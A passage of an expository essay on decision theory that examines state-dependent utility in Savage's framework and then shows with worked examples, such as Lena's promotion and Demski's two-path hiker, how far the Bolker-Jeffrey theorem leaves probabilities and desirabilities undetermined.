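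Savage had presented this anomaly as a difficulty about isolating a decision from the rest of life. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane traced it to the same source as their currency example. The theorist assumes that the convertible has constant value, as the interviewer assumes of the yen, but the convertible's value depends on the events whose probabilities he is trying to measure. On their account, a world's size matters only because the value of a coarser outcome can vary more with the state.

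### Describing outcomes more fully

If so, a finer description of the outcomes should help, and Savage proposed one when Aumann put the case of the sick wife to him. According to Baccelli, his answer amounts to replacing each sum of money with a sum in a given state. Mr Smith's outcomes then include "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed", which can have different utilities without any outcome changing its value. Even the ascetic husband, who would want less money if his wife died, no longer reverses a preference. He prefers $50 to $10 if the operation succeeds and $10 to $50 if it fails, but these preferences now concern four separate outcomes.

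The new description would also correct the measurement if Mr Smith could choose among all the acts that Savage's theory now allows. The downhearted husband thinks his wife's chances are even and would get half as much value from each dollar without her. The theorist offers him a bet in which every prize includes a successful operation. If she survives, he gets "$100 and the operation has succeeded", and if she dies, he gets "$0 and the operation has succeeded". Money keeps its full value in both states, so if we set the value of the second prize at zero, the bet is worth 1/2 × 100 = 50 to him. A coin bet that gives the first prize with probability r and the second otherwise is worth 100r. He is indifferent between the two bets when r is 1/2, which is the probability he gives to her survival.

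But the bet requires the operation to succeed in the state where it kills his wife. Savage's theory includes such acts because it allows any assignment of outcomes to states, and once each outcome names a state, most assignments are contradictory. With two states, three quarters of the acts are impossible, and with three states, 26 out of every 27 are. Constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state, are all impossible, because an outcome such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" can occur in only one of the two states. Yet Savage defines preferences between outcomes by comparing constant acts, and he uses those preferences to interpret bets.

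Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-dependent Utilities*, find the same problem in ordinary cases, including Savage's introductory examples. A constant act that yields a six-egg omelet would have to produce one even when one of the six eggs is rotten. In the picnic example, the friend on a shadeless beach with a new tennis racket would also have to enjoy a refreshing swim there. Using only sums of money as outcomes would avoid these impossible combinations, but Gaifman and Liu think it would also give up the main attraction of Savage's theory, its ability to evaluate outcomes that aren't sums of money or goods.

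They instead reduce the number of constant acts required. For decisions with finitely many acts and outcomes, they show that two are enough, one better than the other. Bets between these two acts determine the probabilities. The utility of any act ranked between them is the probability of an event such that the agent is indifferent between that act and a bet that gives the better constant outcome if the event happens and the worse one if not. The theory then no longer needs the impossible omelets, but the whole assumption of constant value now rests on the two remaining outcomes. If we choose nothing and one dollar for Ada, each exchange rate gets probability 1/3, and if we choose nothing and 100 yen, the probabilities are .4054, .3243 and .2703.

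If Mr Smith imagined the impossible bet and told us what he would prefer, his behaviour could never confirm his answer, and Savage wanted to do without evidence of that kind. Savage allows the theorist to ask people what they would do in a given situation instead of observing them do it, but no one could ever decide whether to accept a bet that awards a successful operation if the operation fails.

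Baccelli also objects that the reply excludes every possible case of state-dependent utility. P3 and P4 were conditions that an agent's preferences might fail to meet, but we can now explain away any failure by redescribing the outcomes. Economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health, and they don't regard this as a fault in their description of the outcomes. A theory meant to measure belief despite such effects needs a way to express them.

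In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) find the same triviality in other disputes. In one case, from the economist Amartya Sen, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She seems to violate the rule that an option chosen from a set should also be chosen from any subset that contains it, since she could have stayed at home both times. We can save the rule by distinguishing tea when only tea is on offer from tea when cocaine is on offer too. But then the smaller set is no longer a subset of the larger one, and the rule holds only because it doesn't apply. Similarly, if every outcome names its state, no possible act gives the same outcome in two states, so P3 doesn't apply to the choices Mr Smith can actually make.

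Baccelli and Mongin accept a redescription if it leads to a theory with content of its own, and they judge each case separately. By that test, Savage's remark about the bathing suit was a good redescription because it explained why someone would want the suit near water and not elsewhere, but adding the name of the state to every outcome explains nothing about Mr Smith.

### Ramsey's neutral propositions

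Ramsey instead starts by looking for a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, which he calls ethically neutral. Suppose "this coin lands heads" is ethically neutral for Mr Smith. If Smith is indifferent between getting the better of two prizes on heads and getting it on tails, with the worse prize in the other case, Ramsey takes him to believe in heads to degree 1/2. An outcome that Smith finds exactly as good as this gamble must then lie halfway in utility between the two prizes. Ramsey repeats this procedure to build a scale of utility, then uses the scale to measure belief in other propositions, including ones that aren't ethically neutral.

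The first step assumes that the prizes are worth the same on heads as on tails. If they weren't, Mr Smith's indifference would fit other degrees of belief in heads equally well. Few people would worry about this with a coin, but it isn't always so clear which propositions are neutral. To find out whether Ada cares about the exchange rate for its own sake, we would compare two situations that differ only in the rate, but we would have to decide whether she has the same number of dollars in both or the same number of yen. On the dollar account she is indifferent if her dollars stay the same, and on the yen account she is indifferent if her yen do.

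Mrs Smith's survival is certainly not neutral for her husband. Ramsey's outcomes are complete courses of the world, so "$50 and she survives" and "$50 and she dies" are different outcomes, and no outcome has to occur in a state that contradicts it. But to place both on one scale, Ramsey needs Mr Smith's preferences about gambles in which the coin determines which of them comes about, while Mr Smith believes that the operation will determine it. Ramsey imagined an experimenter with the powers of the Almighty, who could persuade people to accept such offers. Without one, these gambles go beyond the choices people ordinarily face, much as lotteries over combinations of prizes and states do in later theories.

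Baccelli sees a dilemma for any method of Ramsey's type. If no outcome can occur in two different states, the theory can't express whether an outcome's value varies between states. If some outcomes can, the method faces the same problem as Savage's. He concludes that neither version solves the problem.

### Can constancy be a convention?

Perhaps Savage claims too much in his reply, and the assumption that some outcome has constant value is better regarded as a convention. We might fix the value of a dollar across states just as we choose where to put the zero of a temperature scale. This convention would not make predictions worse, because both accounts of Ada predict the same trades, even after she learns something, as with Mr Smith's test result.

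This seems to me a good defence if we only want to predict Ada's trades. "Ada's probability in dollars" then names the terms on which she bets dollars, and it has a definite value. But switching currencies changes whether a rate of 100 comes out more likely than a rate of 150, whereas switching thermometer scales never changes which of two days comes out hotter. Ada could have an opinion about which rate is more likely, and if she does, at most one of the two conventions describes it correctly.

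Simplicity doesn't decide the matter either. A pair is simpler if its utility depends only on the outcome and not also on the state, but Ada has such a pair in each currency. Baccelli adds that simplicity is usually an argument for keeping an idealization that the theory needs despite evidence against it. Here the rival descriptions fit the same preferences, so he calls state-independent utility "a metaphysical commitment of sorts" rather than an approximation. He also points out that only the attempt to infer beliefs from bets seems to need the assumption, since insurance economics does not use it.

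Savage's instruction to describe outcomes until their value no longer varies could still be good advice. The claim that an outcome's value is constant would then be a substantive claim about the agent, and sometimes we have good grounds for it. Savage's example is a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. The value of a car to an ordinary person doesn't depend on which numbers come up, except through the prizes, so we can safely use the car to measure how likely the person thinks each number is. For Mr Smith, we might look for a prize with no connection to his marriage, such as a donation to a school in another country. If he would care about the school exactly as much if he were widowed, we can infer his even odds from his bets for donations. The theorist has to ask him or know him well to find out whether he would, because the same bets would also fit a man with different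 odds who cared more about the school in one of the two states.

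## Why does Jeffrey's theory fix beliefs and desires less tightly?

Savage's method uses preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible bets such as one that awards a successful operation if the operation fails. Jeffrey's agent ranks only things that could happen, with the probabilities she actually gives them. Jeffrey's theory therefore needs no impossible bets and no outcome of constant value, but it has fewer preferences to work from, which leaves one more number free than in Savage's theorem. We can change that number to raise the probability of everything the agent would welcome and lower the probability of everything she would regret, then adjust her desires to keep her ranking the same.

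### Propositions in place of acts, states and outcomes

In Jeffrey's theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and each has both a probability and a utility, which Jeffrey calls its desirability. We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I take the umbrella". She can also have preferences about things she can't control. Jeffrey's example in *Decision* is preferring a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that you can't affect the weather.

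One of Savage's outcomes was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that even this isn't final. The swimmer might get cramp and then drown, so how much she wants to swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Suppose a swim without cramp has desirability 10, a swim with cramp has −10, and she expects cramp on one swim in ten. The swim then has desirability 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. The −10 is itself an average. If cramp without drowning has desirability 0, cramp with drowning has −1,000, and she thinks one cramp in a hundred ends in drowning, then cramp has desirability 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10.

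The general rule covers any proposition A that can be true in two ways, A₁ and A₂, which exclude each other:

U(A) = [P(A₁) × U(A₁) + P(A₂) × U(A₂)] / P(A).

Dividing the probability of each way A could be true by P(A) gives the probability of that way given A. The desirability of A is therefore the utility the agent expects given A, or how good the news would be if she learned that A was true.

Jeffrey uses this rule to show that someone can prefer A to B without preferring B's being false to A's being false, although the second preference seems to follow from the first. He imagines a man who prefers death to dishonour and means to act on it. In Jeffrey's numbers, being dead tomorrow has desirability 0.5, and being dishonoured today has −2.9 because of a small chance that he would have to live with it. Yet the man also prefers not being dead tomorrow (6.8) to not being dishonoured today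 (5.5), because he could avoid dishonour and still die for some other reason, whereas if he isn't dead, his honour is almost certainly intact.

### Bolker's axioms

Bolker's theorem applies to a collection of propositions called a Boolean algebra. If A and B are in the collection, so are "not A" and "A or B". The collection also contains a proposition T that is always true, such as "it rains or it doesn't", and a proposition F that is never true. The agent ranks every proposition except F.

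The algebra must be atomless, meaning that every proposition except F has a narrower version that is also not F. "I swim" has the narrower version "I swim and get cramp", which has the narrower version "I swim, get cramp and drown", and so on without end. No proposition describes a single possible world completely, so none can serve as an outcome whose value is independent of belief. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, use this feature to model people who discover finer distinctions among their options. In their example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. They discover that "Divide the orange" includes a version in which the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind, which suits both better than an ordinary split.

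The algebra must also be complete, so it contains the disjunction of any set of exclusive propositions, even an infinite set. For example, "The first head comes on an even-numbered toss" is the disjunction of infinitely many propositions, one for each even-numbered toss.

The ordering axiom requires the agent's preferences to be complete and transitive. She must be able to compare "it rains tomorrow" with "I find ten dollars", although both could be true and neither is an option for her.

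Continuity concerns a sequence of propositions that approaches a limit. For example, "the parcel arrives within n days" gets closer to "the parcel arrives" as n grows. If an agent prefers that the parcel arrives over a sunny day, then for large enough n, she must also prefer that it arrives within n days over a sunny day.

Under the averaging axiom, if A and B exclude each other and an agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them. For example, someone who prefers sun to rain must rank "sun or rain" below sun and above rain. An agent who is indifferent between A and B must also be indifferent between either of them and "A or B". The axiom resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence, which also places a mixture of two prospects between them. But Broome points out that Independence requires much more, and requires it for mixtures with any probabilities. In Jeffrey's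 theory A and B keep the probabilities they already have, so an agent can satisfy averaging without accepting Independence, which is disputed.

Averaging also rules out propositions with probability zero, apart from F. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be as good as A, whereas Averaging requires it to be worse. Broome reports that Bolker defends this by saying we can leave out anything to which the agent gives no probability. The axiom helps with the case of the devastated Mr Smith, who would be indifferent to prizes if his wife died. Because of that indifference, Savage's method represented him as certain that she would survive. In Jeffrey's theory he also ranks "she survives" above "she dies". Averaging then requires him to rank T, which here amounts to "she survives or she dies", strictly between them, so every pair that represents him gives her death a positive probability.

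The point of the last axiom, impartiality, is the hardest to see. Suppose Nora holds two tickets in a raffle for a bicycle. Let A be "ticket 1 wins", B "ticket 2 wins" and C "someone else wins". She doesn't care which of her tickets wins, so A and B are equally good, and both are better than C. If winning the bicycle has a desirability of 9, not winning it has a desirability of 0, and each of her tickets has a probability of 0.1, then "A or C" has a desirability of (0.1 × 9 + 0.8 × 0) / 0.9 = 1, and so does "B or C". Now suppose she suspects that ticket 1 has stuck to the side of the drum, so she lowers the probability of A to 0.02 and raises that of C to 0.88. Then "A or C" has a desirability of 0.2 and "B or C" about 0.92. She is indifferent between the two disjunctions only if she thinks her tickets are equally likely to win.

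Impartiality requires this test to give the same answer whatever third proposition we use, as long as it excludes A and B and isn't exactly as good as they are. If Nora is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must also be indifferent between "ticket 1 or my brother's ticket wins" and "ticket 2 or my brother's ticket wins". Savage's P4 serves the same purpose by requiring that an agent's choice between two bets not depend on the prize. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we can explain impartiality only by using expected utility, which the axioms are supposed to justify, but he thinks P4 is no better.

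### The two theorems

Bolker came to the subject from quantum mechanics, where he had hoped to prove theorems about averages. He recalls in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that he "never came close" to proving them. His 1965 dissertation contained the mathematics that Jeffrey needed, and he presented it for decision theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

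The existence theorem says that if an agent's preferences over a complete atomless Boolean algebra satisfy the axioms, then there are two measures, P and V, such that she likes A at least as much as B exactly when

V(A)/P(A) ≥ V(B)/P(B).

A measure gives each proposition a number, and the number for a disjunction of exclusive propositions is the sum of their numbers. P is a probability measure, so it is never negative and P(T) = 1. V can be negative. The desirability of a proposition is the ratio of the two measures, U(A) = V(A)/P(A). To see that this ratio averages properly, take exclusive propositions A and B:

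U(A or B) = [V(A) + V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)] = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

V is the product of probability and utility, like a state-value in Savage's theory.

The uniqueness theorem says which other pairs would serve equally well. P′ and V′ represent the same preferences as P and V exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

V′ = aV + bP and P′ = cV + dP,

with three conditions:

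ad − bc > 0,

cV(T) + d = 1,

cV(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every proposition A except F.

Dividing V′ by P′ gives the new desirability,

U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d),

which is a fractional linear transformation of the old one.

We can plot each proposition A as a point, with P(A) on the horizontal axis and V(A) on the vertical axis. The desirability of A is then the slope of the line from the origin to its point, and the agent's preferences determine only the order of these slopes. Stretching or shearing the plane changes the slopes but can leave their order the same. The first condition rules out a reflection, which would reverse the order. The second gives T a probability of 1, and the third keeps every probability above zero.

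For a direct check, take any two propositions A and B and subtract their new desirabilities:

U′(A) − U′(B) = (ad − bc) × [U(A) − U(B)] / {[cU(A) + d] × [cU(B) + d]}.

Each factor in the denominator is positive, because cU(A) + d equals P′(A)/P(A). Since ad − bc is also positive, the new difference has the same sign as the old one, so the ranking doesn't change.

If c is 0, the second condition makes d equal to 1, so the probabilities stay the same and only the unit and zero of utility can change, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If c isn't 0, the probabilities may change too. This extra freedom is easy to overlook; London and Mohseni, for instance, state the theorem with only a positive linear change of utility, which covers only the case where c is 0.

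The logician Kurt Gödel had some part in Jeffrey's book, *The Logic of Decision*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Gödel invited Jeffrey to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton for 1963–1964, and Jeffrey completed the book there. In *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, Jeffrey credits "Bolker's and Gödel's merciful midwifery (1964)" but doesn't explain what Gödel contributed, so the remark doesn't show whether Gödel helped to find the transformation.

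### One ranking, two opinions

The formulas become much simpler if we give T a desirability of 0. Learning T is learning nothing, so positive desirabilities then belong to good news and negative ones to bad news. Since P(T) = 1, V(T) is also 0. If we keep T at zero after the transformation, then

0 = V′(T) = a × 0 + b × 1, so b = 0, and

1 = P′(T) = c × 0 + d × 1, so d = 1.

The condition ad − bc > 0 becomes a > 0. Replacing V(A) with P(A) × U(A) gives

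P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cU(A)),

U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + cU(A)),

where 1 + cU(A) must be positive for every A. The number a only sets the unit of utility. If c is positive, good news becomes more probable and bad news less probable. If c is negative, the opposite happens. Propositions that are exactly as good as T keep their probabilities.

Suppose Lena's firm is reorganising and she cares only about whether she is promoted (A), keeps her present post (B) or is demoted (C). These are the only possibilities. Every narrower version of A is then as good as A, and the same holds for B and C. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and their desirabilities are 2, 0 and −1. The desirability of T is therefore 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.50 × (−1) = 0, as the simple formulas require.

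Now let a = 1 and c = 0.4. The factor 1 + cU is 1.8 for promotion, 1 for her present post and 0.6 for demotion. We multiply each outcome's probability by its factor and divide its desirability by the same factor.

| Proposition | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
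| A or C | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.55 | −0.91 |
| C | 0.50 | −1 | 0.30 | −1.67 |

The new probabilities of A, B and C add up to 1, and the disjunctions keep their places in the preference ranking. For example, "A or B" has a desirability of (0.45 × 1.11 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.70, or about 0.71, which is still below A and above B. "A or C" is still exactly as desirable as B.

On the first account, Lena thinks she is twice as likely to be demoted as promoted, and she wants promotion twice as much as she wants to avoid demotion. On the second, she thinks promotion is more likely than demotion, but she wants to avoid demotion one and a half times as much as she wants promotion. Her ranking fits both a pessimist who would love to be promoted and an optimist who dreads being demoted.

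Why can't the impartiality test settle which she thinks likelier? It works only for propositions that she finds equally good, like Nora's two tickets. By dividing such propositions into equally probable parts, we can even find the ratio of their probabilities, and the transformation preserves this ratio because equally good propositions have the same factor 1 + cU. Promotion and demotion are not equally good. From Lena's indifference between "A or C" and B we can infer only that

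P(A) × [U(A) − U(B)] = P(C) × [U(B) − U(C)].

This fixes how the odds of promotion versus demotion trade off against the sizes of the gain and the loss, but it doesn't fix the odds or the sizes separately.

The freedom is still much narrower than in Savage's theory without state-independent utility, where almost any probabilities would fit the agent's preferences. In Lena's case, the probability of B is fixed, and choosing the probability of A determines that of C. Jeffrey's theory leaves less freedom because his agent compares propositions such as "promoted" and "demoted", and each comparison involves dividing by a probability. In Savage's theory, every act has an outcome in every state, so the agent's ranking depends only on sums of state-values.

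### What other theories' gambles add

Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey both explain the looser result by the preferences that other theories take as data. Those theories let us attach any prize to any probability or any state. Jeffrey's theory combines prospects only with "or", and each prospect keeps the probability the agent already gives it, conditional on the disjunction.

If we could offer Lena a lottery with stipulated 1/2 chances of promotion and demotion, we could tell the two accounts apart. On the first account, the lottery is worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0.5, so she would prefer it to keeping her present post. On the second, it is worth 1/2 × 1.11 + 1/2 × (−1.67), or about −0.28, so she would rather keep her post.

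We might try to find the same lottery among the propositions she already ranks. Let C₁ be a version of "she is demoted" with half its probability, such as "she is demoted and a certain fair coin lands heads". On the first account, A and C₁ each have probability 0.25, so "A or C₁" is an even chance of promotion or demotion. On the second, A has probability 0.45 and C₁ has 0.15, so the same proposition is a 3/4 chance of promotion. Both accounts rank it above her present post, giving it desirabilities of 0.5 and about 0.42 respectively.

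A real coin toss wouldn't help either. Suppose Lena's manager might toss a coin, promote her on heads and demote her on tails. On the first account, she gives heads a probability of 1/2 if the manager does this. On the second account, which the transformation produces, she gives heads 3/4 in that case, although she still gives the same coin 1/2 when nothing depends on it. We might want to reject the second account because that is a strange thing to believe about a coin, but we would then be assuming something about Lena's beliefs that her ranking doesn't supply. The theories that fix beliefs and desires more tightly include the probability of 1/2 in the description of the option, so her own opinion of the coin doesn't matter.

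Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, calls impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". The axiom replaces the coin when we compare equally good propositions, but it does not settle comparisons between propositions of unequal value, as the stipulated lottery would.

The manager's coin toss is at least possible, but Broome describes a gamble that isn't, in which the weather will be fine tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin toss can determine the weather, so to rank this gamble an agent has to imagine a world in which causes work differently. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that an agent can keep her actual beliefs about causes. In his theory, an impossible combination such as "the operation fails and it has succeeded" is the impossible proposition F, which she doesn't have to rank.

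### Is the exchange worth it?

Jeffrey's theory avoids several difficulties that Savage's couldn't. Mr Smith can rank "I have $50 and she survives" and "I have $50 and she dies" as two ordinary propositions, and neither theorem assumes that the money is worth the same to him in both. But his preferences may still not tell us what he believes. Suppose he thinks his wife has an even chance of survival, and assigns a desirability of 1 to her survival and −1 to her death. If nothing he might learn would be as bad as −3, we can set c to 1/3. The probability of her survival then rises to 1/2 × 4/3 = 2/3, the same figure that Savage's method gave for the downhearted husband. The desirability of her survival becomes 0.75 and that of her death −1.5. The same preferences therefore fit both even chances and a better prognosis combined with a greater fear of losing her.

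Jeffrey's theory is realistic about causes but unrealistic in other ways. It requires a complete ranking of infinitely many propositions, each divisible without end, which no one has. It also requires some preferences that no choice could reveal. We can ask Lena whether she would rather learn that it will be sunny tomorrow or that her parcel will arrive, but she can't choose to make either happen. Savage's theory requires some choices that no one could face, but anyone who shares his wish to rely on behaviour may find Jeffrey's theory no improvement.

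Keeping an agent's beliefs intact causes a different problem when her acts are evidence of something they don't cause. Broome explains it with a prisoner's dilemma between twins. You and your twin must each act nice or nasty, without influencing each other. You get 5 if both act nice, 1 if both act nasty, 7 if only you are nasty, and 0 if only you are nice. If you give a probability of 0.9 to her acting the same way as you, because you know she thinks much as you do, acting nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But whatever she does, you get more by being nasty, so most people conclude that a selfish person should be nasty. Broome replies that the theory may fail as a guide to decisions and still be right about value, because you would have reason to be pleased if you learned that you were going to act nice. This reply helps clarify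 what desirability measures, but it doesn't reduce the non-uniqueness, since the transformed pair ranks every piece of news the same way.

The lack of a unique probability function may not be a problem for Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey thought that people's opinions are usually imprecise, and he represented them by sets of probability functions. Hájek (2004), in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, thinks this view fits well with the many probability functions that represent one ranking. But he finds it implausible that every agent has imprecise opinions, which would follow if no one's desirabilities could be unbounded both above and below.

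Lena's ranking doesn't look like that of someone with imprecise beliefs and definite desires. Suppose her desirabilities were 2, 0 and −1, and she couldn't decide between the two sets of probabilities. With the first set, "promoted or demoted" would be exactly as good as keeping her post. With the second, it would be worth (0.45 × 2 − 0.30 × 1) / 0.75 = 0.8, which is better than keeping her post. She would then have no settled preference between the two prospects, but in fact she is exactly indifferent. To read her as undecided between the probabilities, we would have to suppose that her desires are unsettled too, and that each possible set of beliefs is paired with the one set of desires, up to a choice of unit and zero, that leaves every preference unchanged.

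## How far can probabilities and utilities move in Jeffrey's theory?

Probabilities and utilities can move as far as the agent's best and worst prospects allow. Apart from the unit and zero of utility, we can change only the number c, and only so far as no proposition gets a negative probability. For Lena, this allows any probability of demotion between 0 and 0.75. For someone who thinks much better and much worse things could happen, the possible changes may be too small to notice.

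### Propositions as arrows

Abram Demski, who credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, draws each proposition as an arrow from the origin to its point on the plot of P and V. Lena's arrow for promotion goes 0.25 right and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 up. Her arrow for keeping her post goes 0.25 right and stays level, and her arrow for demotion goes 0.5 right and 0.5 down.

If A and B exclude each other, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows, found by placing them end to end. Lena's three arrows add up to T's arrow, which goes 1 to the right and stays level. Preference goes by slope, and the sum of two arrows always points in a direction between them, which gives the averaging axiom.

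We can measure Lena's probabilities from any straight line through the origin that has all the arrows strictly on one side. The distances of the arrows' tips from the line, scaled so that T gets 1, give a probability function that fits her preferences. Her original probabilities are distances from the vertical axis. If we tilt the top of that line to the left, the upward arrows end up further from it and the downward ones closer, so good news becomes more probable and bad news less probable. We could also keep the line fixed and rotate the arrows, as Demski does, provided they all stay to the right of the vertical axis.

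Vladimir Nesov had noticed earlier that probability and V can play the same role. If we raise Lena's desirabilities by 2 and then halve them, they become 2, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying these by her probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 gives V values of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. These are positive and add up to 1, so V now obeys the laws of probability, and we can use it as her probability function. If promotion has probability 0.50 and the other two outcomes 0.25 each, desirabilities of −0.5, −1 and −2 give the same ranking as before. In the picture, this change rotates all the arrows by a quarter turn.

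### Two paths and two worlds

In Demski's example, a hiker chooses between two paths without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (desirability 1) and the right path to badlands full of bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). Suppose she considers all four combinations of path and world equally likely. Going left has a desirability of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−0.5) = 0.25, and going right has −0.25, so she goes left.

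If we rotate the arrows 30 degrees anticlockwise, each arrow's horizontal part becomes 0.866 × P − 0.5 × V, and its vertical part becomes 0.5 × P + 0.866 × V. T's arrow now extends only 0.866 to the right, so we divide all the horizontal parts by 0.866 to make the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the vertical parts by the same number keeps the slopes unchanged.

| | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
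|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |
| Left path | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.428 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.572 | 0.29 |

The hiker still goes left, but for strange reasons. If she goes left, the probability that she is in Right World is now 0.322 / 0.428, or about 75%, where it used to be 50%. She treats her own choice as evidence that she is in the world where it is the wrong choice. She goes left anyway because the city has become so attractive. The difference between the two paths has grown from 2 to 4 in Left World, and only from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World. (Demski gives the last figure as 0.9, which is a slip.)

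Each world still has an overall probability of 1/2. Only the connection between path and world has changed. If we knew that the hiker saw no such connection, we could reject every account except the original. But we can't learn that from her ranking of propositions, just as we couldn't learn from Lena's ranking what she thought of her manager's coin.

The rotation is the transformation from Lena's case with c = −0.577, followed by a change of unit and zero. The rotation is limited because the steepest arrow, for the golden city, starts at 45 degrees. Rotating it by another 45 degrees makes it vertical and gives the city a probability of zero.

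### The limits on c

The general limits follow from the rule that 1 + cU(A) must be positive for every proposition A. Set the desirability of T at 0 again, and suppose that the agent's best proposition has desirability M and her worst has −m. If c is positive, 1 + cU is smallest for the worst proposition, where it equals 1 − cm, so c must be less than 1/m. If c is negative, 1 + cU is smallest for the best proposition, where it equals 1 + cM, so c must be greater than −1/M. Together,

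−1/M < c < 1/m.

Lena's best prospect is worth 2 and her worst −1, so c lies between −0.5 and 1. The probability of demotion is 0.5 × (1 − c), which can take any value between 0 and 0.75. The probability of promotion has the same range, since the two probabilities always add up to 0.75.

| c | Probability of promotion | Desirability of promotion | Probability of demotion | Desirability of demotion |
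|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.49 | 0.005 | 100 | 0.745 | −0.67 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 0.30 | −1.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.745 | 0.67 | 0.005 | −100 |

The accounts in the top and bottom rows both fit Lena's preferences exactly. In the top row, she thinks she has almost no chance of promotion but wants it about 150 times as much as she wants to avoid demotion. In the bottom row, she is terrified of demotion but almost sure it won't happen.

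In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2022) study a theory that combines Jeffrey's ranking of events with a finite list of Savage's outcomes. They prove that the probability functions that fit a given ranking can always be ordered from more pessimistic to more optimistic, and that each goes with only one utility function, up to unit and zero. One probability function is more optimistic than another if, for any two outcomes, it gives higher odds to the better one than the other does. In their numerical example, three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. The same ranking fits probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 with utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1. The odds of the best outcome against the worst have tripled, and the ratio of the upper utility step to the lower one has shrunk to a third. For any three neighbouring outcomes, this ratio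 always shrinks by the same factor as the odds grow.

Lena's beliefs can vary so much because she considers nothing much better than promotion or much worse than demotion. Suppose that, whatever happens at work, she also sees a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and an equal chance of a windfall worth 10,000. The two cancel out, so her other desirabilities stay the same, but c must now lie between −0.0001 and 0.0001. The probability of promotion can then vary only from 0.24995 to 0.25005. If she feared the disaster but had no hope of the windfall, only the upper limit on c would tighten. We could still describe her as nearly certain to miss promotion, but at most as only slightly more optimistic than in our original description.

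### Probabilities that don't move

The probability that Lena keeps her post stays at 0.25 whatever c is, because that outcome is exactly as good as T. For the same reason, the probability of "promoted or demoted" stays at 0.75, and the probability of each world in Demski's example doesn't change. The agent needn't be indifferent about such a proposition in the ordinary sense. Lena cares a great deal whether she is promoted or demoted, but learning only that one of the two will happen is neither good nor bad news for her.

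A proof by Broome implies that, for any number between 0 and 1, some proposition exactly as good as T has that probability. Lena therefore has a complete scale of fixed probabilities, like the sequences of coin tosses that Savage uses. But we can't use it to measure her chance of promotion, because the impartiality test works only for equally good propositions.

A person's preferences can sometimes show which of two propositions she thinks is more likely, even if they aren't equally good. Suppose someone in a raffle would rather win the car than the bicycle, and the bicycle rather than nothing, but ranks "I win the bicycle or nothing" above "I win the car or nothing". If she thought the car at least as likely as the bicycle, "the car or nothing" would offer a better prize with at least as good a chance, so she would have to rank it higher. Every assignment of probabilities and utilities that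 fits her preferences must therefore make the bicycle more likely. Nesov uses a similar example to show that we can't reproduce every possible ranking by changing only the utilities.

### When desirability has no limits

As the best and worst prospects become more extreme, the range of c shrinks. If desirabilities have no lower limit, c can't be positive, because some proposition would have a desirability below −1/c and its probability would become negative. If they have no upper limit, c can't be negative, for the same reason. c must therefore be 0 if and only if desirabilities have no limit in either direction. The probabilities are then unique, and utility is as tightly determined as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

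For example, suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, another toss decides whether the player gains or loses n units of utility. Gaining n units and losing n units each have probability 1/2^(n+1). If we set c to 0.01, the factor for losing 101 units is 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, which would make its new probability negative. If we set c to −0.01, the same happens to a gain of 101. Any nonzero c, however small, would make some probabilities negative, because there is no limit to how many tails can come before the first head.

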